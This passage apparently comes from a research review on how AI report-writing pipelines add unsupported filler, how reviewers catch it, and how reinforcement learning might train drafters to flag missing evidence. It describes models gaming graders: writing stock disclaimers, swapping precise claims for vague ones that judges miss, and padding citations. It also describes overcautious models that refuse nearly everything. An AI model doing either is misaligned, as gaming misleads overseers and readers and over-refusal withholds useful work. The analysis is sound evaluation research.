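The problems in both cases were mostly invented citations or quotations, which are among the easiest faults to catch because a reviewer can look up each reference and search for each quotation in its supposed source. Either reviewers skipped this step for the false items, or they accepted sources that didn't fully match. Readers who know that a project had a fact-checker still don't know which sentences that person compared with a source.

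Cases like these also give a misleading picture of what goes wrong most often. An outsider can expose an invented quotation without seeing anyone's notes, and the person quoted may do so unprompted. But no outsider can prove that "The renovation required substantial investment" had no basis, and the news probably wouldn't cover it if they could. Publishers who respond to these scandals by checking only references and quotations will miss most evidence-free elaboration.

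### Better ways to review a draft

The reviewer should receive the notes, the brief and the search log with the draft. A sensible procedure is to read the notes first, list what they establish, and then mark every sentence in the draft that goes beyond the list. This keeps the draft's confident tone from influencing how the reviewer sees the evidence. The specialists in the DeepFact study improved when they saw evidence for each verdict, and reviewers using FactReview found more problems in scientific papers. Neither experiment tested this exact procedure or used a writing pipeline's notes.

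Citation checks often skip uncited sentences. Huang and colleagues point out that these sentences often combine material from several documents, which also makes them harder to verify. An editor can set aside the sentences with citations and decide whether each remaining sentence is a transition, a recap, common knowledge or a claim that needs a source. In the library draft, this would isolate the sentences about substantial investment and the residents' welcome. A model tested on a similar sorting task in the DEER benchmark was only moderately accurate, so a person should probably handle the borderline cases.

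Auditing a random sample of claims is better for measuring how reliable a pipeline is than for cleaning up a particular report. If 20 of a report's 200 claims are unsupported, checking 20 claims at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. If only four are unsupported, the chance falls to 35%. In both cases, the audit will find on average only a tenth of the unsupported claims. The sample has to include uncited sentences and background material, which reviewers might otherwise skip as unimportant.

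The closest test of partial auditing is a simulation in which Huang and colleagues reviewed a random share of the disputes between the agents and the current labels. After three rounds, accuracy was 85.3% when they reviewed half of the disputes, 89.5% when they reviewed three-quarters, and 90.9% when they reviewed them all. This suggests that an editor with limited time can get much of the benefit of a full review, but the agents had already narrowed the list to disputed claims. A random sample of all claims would contain many more that are fine.

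A publisher can test its reviewers by secretly adding unsupported sentences to a report, then removing them before publication. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted sentences, the estimated catch rate is 60%. If the same reviewer also finds 30 unsupported sentences that were already in the report, the report probably contained about 50 (30 / 0.6), so about 20 remain.

The estimate assumes that the planted sentences are as hard to spot as the real ones. Huang and colleagues showed that hidden tests can reveal a serious weakness in expert review, but they planted errors mostly by changing specific claims. A better test for evidence-free elaboration would be to remove the notes on one item in the brief, let the drafter write the section anyway, and see whether the reviewer catches the filler it produces.

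One person should be responsible for confirming that the whole report follows from its evidence, with the authority to cut a sentence or send any section back. The best evidence for this is the success of the safety lead in experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, which involved AI agents and other kinds of work. Naming that person also gives readers someone to ask about a claim. The role won't help much if the person receives only the finished draft, because they will still lack the information needed to check it.

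### Wikipedia's rules

English Wikipedia has faced these problems on a large scale, and its volunteers have moved from judging the text to restricting how people produce it. In August 2025, they adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete pages with clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as remarks addressed to a chatbot's user and references that don't exist. The rule is practical because reviewers can find these signs without researching the subject, but an article with real references and smooth, unsupported sentences can pass.

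In March 2026, Wikipedia went further and prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with limited exceptions such as basic copyediting of an editor's own writing. The rule makes sense for volunteers, since a chatbot can produce in seconds an article that takes hours to verify. But it is hard to enforce when the AI writing isn't obvious, and it may exclude some accurate, well-sourced text.

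Wiki Education requires people whose text it has removed to quote the source paragraph behind each claim before the text is restored. An AI writing pipeline can copy this requirement. Whoever wants to publish a claim then has to find the evidence for it, and a reviewer can compare two short passages instead of searching for evidence that may not exist.

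## Whether training can make a drafter flag gaps

Review deals with unsupported sentences after a model has written them. Developers can also try to change the drafter so that it writes "Searches found no figure for the cost" instead of "The renovation required substantial investment."

Most attempts to train a drafter to flag gaps use reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A drafter will learn to flag gaps this way only if flagging a gap scores higher than filling it.

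### Why guessing scores well

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess for much the same reason that students guess in exams. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses scores higher, even though the one that admits uncertainty is more trustworthy. Developers choose and tune models by these scores, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

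The follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives a real example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

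The researchers propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns an average of p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, so guessing beats abstaining only when p is above 75%. They gave an equivalent rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four would have scored higher by never answering. Stating the penalty evidently wasn't enough to make these models abstain as often as they should have.

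Ordinary accuracy scoring can also discourage developers from fixing the problem. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested a fix in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The fix lowered Gemini 3 Pro's plain accuracy from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated a one-point penalty for errors, the fix raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

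A drafter faces a similar choice at a gap in its notes, except that its score depends on whether a checker catches the sentence. Suppose filler that passes earns 1 point, filler that the checker catches costs 3, and a flag earns 0. If the checker catches filler with probability d, its expected value is:

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−3) = 1 − 4d

Filler therefore scores higher than a flag whenever d, the share of filler the checker catches, is below 25%. If the checker catches only 10%, a filler sentence averages 0.6 points, and the penalty would have to exceed 9 points for a flag to score higher.

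Raising the penalty makes wrongly rejected sentences more harmful to training, so the checker's accuracy limits how good the training signal can be. If a checker wrongly rejects a supported sentence with probability e, that sentence is worth 1 − 4e points on average. At an error rate of 30%, which is within the range that Leung and colleagues found for citation judges, it is worth −0.2 points, so the drafter would do better to flag a gap that doesn't exist.

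Some developers train report writers with no such checker. The quality reward in *O-Researcher* (2026) comes from an LLM judge that reads the question and the report and grades comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. None of these criteria tests whether a source supports a sentence, so plausible filler is unlikely to lose points and may gain some for comprehensiveness.

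Training models to reason can make them less likely to abstain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The paper attributes this to the same incentive, since declining never earns a reward if only a correct final answer does. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a reward for checking whether the task contains all the necessary information improved abstention in four model families, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

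### Teaching a model to keep to its notes

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) is about a closely related skill, writing a long text without adding anything to the supplied facts. The model is given an instruction and a list of short claims. In the "full" version of the task, the text has to include every claim and no others. In the "partial" version, the model can choose the relevant claims but still can't add any.

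To score a text, one model splits it into claims and another compares them with the list:

- **Precision** is the share of claims in the text that match a claim on the list.
- **Recall** is the share of claims on the list that appear in the text.
- **F1** combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The library notes contain four claims: the reopening date, the 14 months and the two visitor counts. Suppose a draft gives the date and both counts, leaves out the 14 months, and adds that the renovation required substantial investment and that residents welcomed it. Its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4, and its F1 is 67%. The full version uses F1, while the partial version allows omissions and so uses only precision.

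A claim in the text counts as supported only if it means the same as a claim on the list, so "Visits rose by about 41%" would count as an addition even though it follows from the notes. A drafter that learned to maximize this score might avoid useful calculations.

He and colleagues report that leading models hallucinated in over 70% of outputs, but that figure includes omissions. It comes from the full version, where no model got a perfect F1 on more than 30% of texts, and a text that adds nothing but leaves out one claim also misses a perfect F1. In the partial version, 68% of GPT-4o's texts contained no unsupported claims, so about a third contained at least one. The leading models in the test were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so neither number describes current drafters.

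The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in four steps:

1. **Imitation.** They trained it on instructions, lists of claims and good texts that match the lists. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate examples.
2. **Deletion.** They took a good text, randomly deleted some of its claims from the list, and had the fine-tuned model write a new text from the rest.
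3. **Pairing.** They turned the two texts into a preference pair. With the full list, the original text wins because the new one leaves things out. With the shortened list, the new text wins because the original still contains the deleted claims.
4. **Preference training.** They trained the model to make the winning text more likely than the losing one.

In the library example, the deletion might remove the visitor counts. A text stating that visits rose from 41,000 to 58,000 would then lose, although it is true and well written, because the shortened notes don't contain those numbers. This teaches the model to write only what the notes support, as a drafter needs to do.

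The method raised average F1, its own measure, from 69.1% to 91.0%, about level with GPT-4o's 90.5%. Imitation alone accounted for more than half of the gain. In the partial version, precision rose from 73.6% to 93.3%, but about half of the texts still contained at least one unsupported claim. Ratings for following instructions rose slightly, from 3.75 to 3.92 out of 5. These ratings matter because a model could get a perfect F1 by pasting the claims together, but texts made that way averaged only 2.01.

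However, the task assumes that the notes are adequate, since He and colleagues require each list to contain enough claims to carry out the instruction. They choose between the two kinds of pair by using a reference model to estimate how likely each text is given only the instruction. If the new text is much less likely, the deletion has probably removed something essential, so the pair uses the full list instead. This keeps the model helpful, but it steers training away from notes that lack an essential fact, which are the notes most likely to lead to evidence-free elaboration.

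When the shortened list is preferred, the model learns to omit the missing fact rather than flag that it is missing. A flag such as "The notes don't give the cost" would lower precision, since it matches no claim on the list. The benchmark also penalizes refusals. One task asks for biographies with the names swapped, such as one describing Oscar Wilde as a founder of quantum mechanics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently declined to write these false biographies and scored 1%.

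Trainers could probably adapt the method to teach a drafter to flag gaps. They know which claims they deleted from the notes, so they could prefer a text that states what the shortened notes don't cover over both the original text and one that silently omits the deleted claims.

### Rewarding a response to missing evidence

Three projects from 2026 reward a model for responding to a gap. All of them create the gaps by removing information, so the trainers know what is missing without relying on a checker.

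GRACE, from Zhao and colleagues, uses questions whose supporting passages are already marked. Half of the training cases include those passages, and the other half replace them with distractors. The distractors come from several search methods so that they vary in how closely they relate to the question, which keeps the model from spotting a gap just because the passages are off topic.

The model has to either quote its evidence and answer or give a disclaimer that the evidence is insufficient. The reward comes in stages:

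| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, but wrong about whether the evidence is sufficient | 0.5 |
| Correctly gives the disclaimer | 1.5 |
| Correctly uses the evidence | 1.5, plus a bonus for the right quotation and answer |

After the disclaimer, the model can still answer from memory, but that answer gets no reward. When the evidence is missing, an answer presented as supported is always rewarded less than a disclaimer, so the model has no incentive to guess.

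Zhao and colleagues tested GRACE on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia. The table shows results for the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with different training. TrustAlign and ARENA are earlier methods.

| Training | QASPER: correct answers | QASPER: gaps flagged | HotpotQA: correct answers | HotpotQA: gaps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
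| None | 79% | 42% | 90% | 61% |
| Imitation (SFT) | 62% | 67% | 84% | 44% |
| TrustAlign | 37% | 61% | 11% | 97% |
| ARENA | 74% | 21% | 91% | 39% |
| GRACE | 74% | 75% | 92% | 66% |

GRACE had the best balance, but the gain varied a lot. It flagged 33 percentage points more gaps on QASPER and only 5 more on HotpotQA. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller difference could be chance. The method also needs training questions with marked evidence, which most report topics don't have.

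*Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIL, which teaches a model to ask for information it lacks. The researchers had noticed that models often begin by saying they need more information, then write something like "let us assume" and continue with an invented number. They deleted a sentence containing a necessary number from school math problems.

In training, a model that correctly identifies the gap receives the missing sentence and can then solve the problem. The reward for identifying the gap halves with each turn the model spends on the problem before identifying it. Solving the completed problem earns a separate, larger reward. Half of the training problems have no gap, and the model loses points if it asks for clarification on those.

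| Model | Training | Gaps noticed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| | prompt only | 45.7% | 21.0% |
| | imitation (SFT) | 64.6% | 31.6% |
| | GRIL | 90.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | 28.0% | 20.6% |
| | prompt only | 81.5% | 54.9% |
| | imitation (SFT) | 90.3% | 62.7% |
| | GRIL | 88.0% | 73.5% |

The jump from 4.6% to 90.8% is for a tiny model. For the model twice its size, a prompt warning that information might be missing produced most of the improvement in noticing gaps, and imitation did slightly better than GRIL. GRIL's advantage with the larger model was in using the missing sentence once it was provided.

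In a pipeline, the drafter could ask the searcher for the cost of the renovation in the same way, but the searcher might not find it. Qiu and colleagues tested something similar by having the simulated user reply "I don't know". The smaller model's success rate rose from 62.5% to 86.7%, as it more often stopped instead of inventing a number. The larger model's rate barely changed, from 89.1% to 89.5%.

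In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward some responses to a gap more than others. Their training also uses reasoning problems with missing or altered conditions. The table applies their reward to an invented question about what the library's renovation cost per extra yearly visit.

| Behavior | Reward | Library example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the missing fact | 1.0 | "What was the total cost?" |
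| Give a conditional answer | 0.6 | "Divide the total cost by 17,000." |
| Decline | 0.3 | "The notes don't contain enough information." |
| State an assumption | −0.3 | "Assuming a total of $2 million, about $118." |
| Invent the fact silently | −1.0 | "About $118." |

The conditional answer is particularly useful for a drafter because it uses what the notes do contain. Readers can see the assumption, so the answer isn't evidence-free elaboration. But the reward still discourages this answer because nothing supports the $2 million.

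The test set has 274 problems, and GPT-5 sorts the responses into the same five categories. Qwen3-8B scored 22.81 before training and 51.73 after this training. From the same starting point, RL that rewarded only correct answers instead lowered the score to 8.66, making the model much worse at handling gaps. A simpler method that rewarded only "I don't know" scored 48.72, close to the full method.

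The grading scheme favors the full method because the researchers used the same ranking of behaviors for both the reward and the test. They acknowledge this and call for independent scoring. The simpler method declined more often on two other sets of unanswerable problems, so the full method's advantage is mainly that it gives more informative responses.

### Objecting without being asked

A drafter working on a section has instructions to write, so it has to notice gaps without being told to look for them. Yin (2026) tested a similar situation in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, using causal claims that rested on flawed statistics, such as a survey analysis that ignores people who didn't respond. The prompts told the model to act on the analysis and didn't invite it to evaluate anything.

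Yin compared four models. The first was Qwen2.5-14B without extra training. The second had general training in reasoning. The third learned from examples of good refusals and then from RL, with a penalty for rejecting sound claims. The fourth was a placebo that went through the same training with answers that had been shuffled so they no longer fit the claims.

| Model | Correct refusals of flawed claims | Wrong refusals of sound claims |
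|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 25% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning training | 10% | 28.5% |
| Training to refuse flawed claims | 100% | 1.1% |
| Scrambled placebo | 5% | 91.1% |

The trained model's refusals also named the specific flaw in each claim. When Yin explicitly asked for an evaluation, the untrained model caught 75% to 85% of the flaws, so the training mostly got the model to use an ability it already had. If drafters are similar, they may be able to recognize a gap when asked and still not flag it when told to write a section.

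The placebo shows how misleading an automatic judge can be. The judge rated 56.2% of the placebo's refusals of flawed claims as correct, but raters who didn't know which model wrote each response accepted only 5.0%. The placebo rejected almost everything, presumably with reasons that didn't fit. The same kind of judge supplied the reward during training, so it could easily have rewarded worthless refusals.

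RL may not have mattered here, because a version trained only by imitation also reached 100%, which left no room to measure any further gain. This conflicts with *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), where imitation alone left search agents refusing only 10% to 13% of the time. Deciding whether search results contain an answer may be harder to learn by imitation than spotting flawed statistical arguments, which follow a few recurring patterns.

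The study's most important limit for writing pipelines is that the trained models judged claims someone else had written and didn't draft anything. Each model was tested on only 40 flawed claims, so the true rate for the trained model could be as low as about 91%. All but five of the 281 sound claims resembled the training material. The 1.1% comes from an automatic judge, although a recheck of 18 responses found at most one wrong refusal. The masked raters were also language models, and Yin didn't record which ones. Yin trained models from only one family.

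### Too many flags

Training can make a model too cautious. In the GRACE comparison, TrustAlign flagged 97% of the gaps on HotpotQA but correctly answered only 11% of the questions that had enough evidence. A drafter this cautious would rarely fill gaps with invented details, but its report would contain too little information to be of much use.

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led a model trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. This is probably because early answers are almost always wrong, so refusing earns more reward than trying to answer. Once the model refuses everything, it gets no practice at answering correctly.

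Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, found a subtler version of the problem in a system like a small writing pipeline. A searcher collects evidence, and a generator either answers from it or abstains. The generator earns a point for answering correctly when the evidence is sufficient, or for abstaining when it isn't. The searcher earns a point only if the evidence is sufficient and the generator doesn't abstain, so neither loses points for the other's mistakes.

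Suppose there is a 60% chance that the evidence is sufficient, and the generator answers correctly half the time when it is. Answering earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points on average, but abstaining earns 0.4. The generator therefore scores higher by abstaining, even though the evidence is probably sufficient. A drafter that struggles with complicated notes could likewise learn to flag them as inadequate.

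Park and colleagues deal with this by adding irrelevant passages to sufficient evidence during training. The answer is still there, so the generator has to learn to find it and earns nothing by abstaining. Their system answered more questions correctly than the best earlier methods, averaging 42.3% against 40.3% with one model and 47.2% against 45.6% with another. But they turned abstention off for these tests, so the results show that the training improved searching and answering but don't measure how well the system would flag gaps for readers.

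Another remedy is to limit the share of training examples that have gaps. Tong and colleagues tried three proportions:

| Problems with gaps | Score for handling gaps | School math | Competition math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

They chose 30% as a compromise. The right proportion for a drafter is unknown and probably depends on how often its notes fall short.

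### Flags that satisfy only the grader

A model can also learn to flag gaps with a stock phrase. GRACE rewards a model for putting a disclaimer in the right place, and GRIL's models write "insufficient information" when they need clarification. Neither reward requires a sentence that an editor could act on. Tong and colleagues' models learned to decline first, and were slower to learn to ask questions or give conditional answers. If a reward only checks that a flag is present, the model will probably learn to write the easiest one.

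Yin's results show that models can learn to name the specific problem, at least for familiar statistical flaws. Trainers can require the same when they delete evidence from a drafter's notes. If they removed the cost, the grader can check whether the flag mentions it, which is much easier than judging whether a flag is helpful in general.

The rest of the draft is harder to grade, because the model can learn any flaw its judge misses. Developers of citation rewards already expect this. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write peer reviews and replies, penalizes a response with more than 3.5 citations per source, since otherwise an agent could gain points by repeating citations. Vague sentences are a less obvious risk. The tests of citation checkers showed that judges have trouble with them, so a drafter penalized for errors the judge catches may replace "The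 renovation cost $2.3 million" with "The renovation required substantial investment." That would reduce false precision but increase evidence-free elaboration.

The model's writing changes as it learns, so a grader that was accurate on early drafts may not be accurate on later ones. Checking the grader against people's judgments during training, and not just beforehand, would help to catch this.

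### From short answers to long reports

Several teams now train report-writing models with rewards for citations or factual support, which comes closer to a real pipeline. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) compares a draft's citations with reference citations and gives a score of zero if any are hallucinated. This targets bad citations more than uncited sentences.

*DeepRubric* (2026) also scores uncited sentences. For a claim with citations, a judge checks whether the sources support it and whether the cited passages are relevant. For a claim without citations, the judge decides whether it needs a source. If it does, it gets zero for recall. Otherwise, it gets full marks.

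For a library report with two well-cited sentences, the table shows how the drafter's handling of the missing cost affects the citation score, assuming the reward averages the scores of individual claims.

| Sentence about the cost | Judge's decision | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| "The renovation required substantial investment." | needs a source | 67% |
| "The renovation required substantial investment." | needs no source | 100% |
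| None | nothing to judge | 100% |
| "Searches found no figure for the cost." | needs a source | 67% |
| "Searches found no figure for the cost." | needs no source | 100% |

This reward makes filler risky, which improves on rewards that ignore support. But flagging a gap never scores better than saying nothing and sometimes scores worse, so the reward trains the drafter to leave gaps unmentioned, as the training by He and colleagues does. If another part of the reward gives points for covering the cost, the drafter may go back to filler because the judge might exempt it.

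Citation rewards also don't prevent smoothing. DeepRubric's reward is adapted from one used for DR Tulu, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that more than half of DR Tulu's main conclusions were materially misleading.

Rewards for factual accuracy have a related weakness, because a model can raise its accuracy by writing less. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that adds points for detail and relevance to prevent very short answers. But the points for detail may restore some of the pressure to fill a section.

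To discourage filler, *Thomson* (2026) uses a judge that checks claims against evidence and also labels each sentence of a research report as material, supporting or non-essential. The reward is the average weight of the labels. A sentence is material if removing it would change the report's advice. By that test, "The renovation required substantial investment" should score low. A flag that the cost is missing could score high, but only if the judge recognized that knowing this might change a town council's decision.

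A drafter could also learn to report faults in its own work. *FineRef* (2026) trains a model to write a text with citations, classify the citation errors and then correct them. The model earns separate rewards for identifying the type of error, for the quality of each version, and for improving on its first attempt. Similar training could teach a drafter to mark which of its sentences have no basis in the notes. *FineRef*'s error categories concern citations, so the paper doesn't show whether a model can recognize a sentence it wrote from memory.

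The evidence that gap-flagging transfers to long reports is weak. GRIL improved gap detection in general-knowledge questions after training only on math, which suggests the skill isn't tied to one subject. But each of those questions had one missing fact and one correct answer, whereas a report has many items to cover, and the notes for it often cover an item only partly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* lists partial answers in long-form writing as an open problem.

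Length also makes the reward harder to learn from. If a grader averages its scores over a report's 200 sentences, replacing one filler sentence with a good flag changes the total by at most half a percentage point, which could easily be less than the grader's ordinary inconsistency. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) reports persistent trade-offs in training report writers and suggests that too little feedback over very long runs may be the cause. It proposes dividing the work into stages, each with its own reward. For a drafter, one stage could be writing a single section from notes with a known gap, so that the section's score depends heavily on how the model handles the gap.
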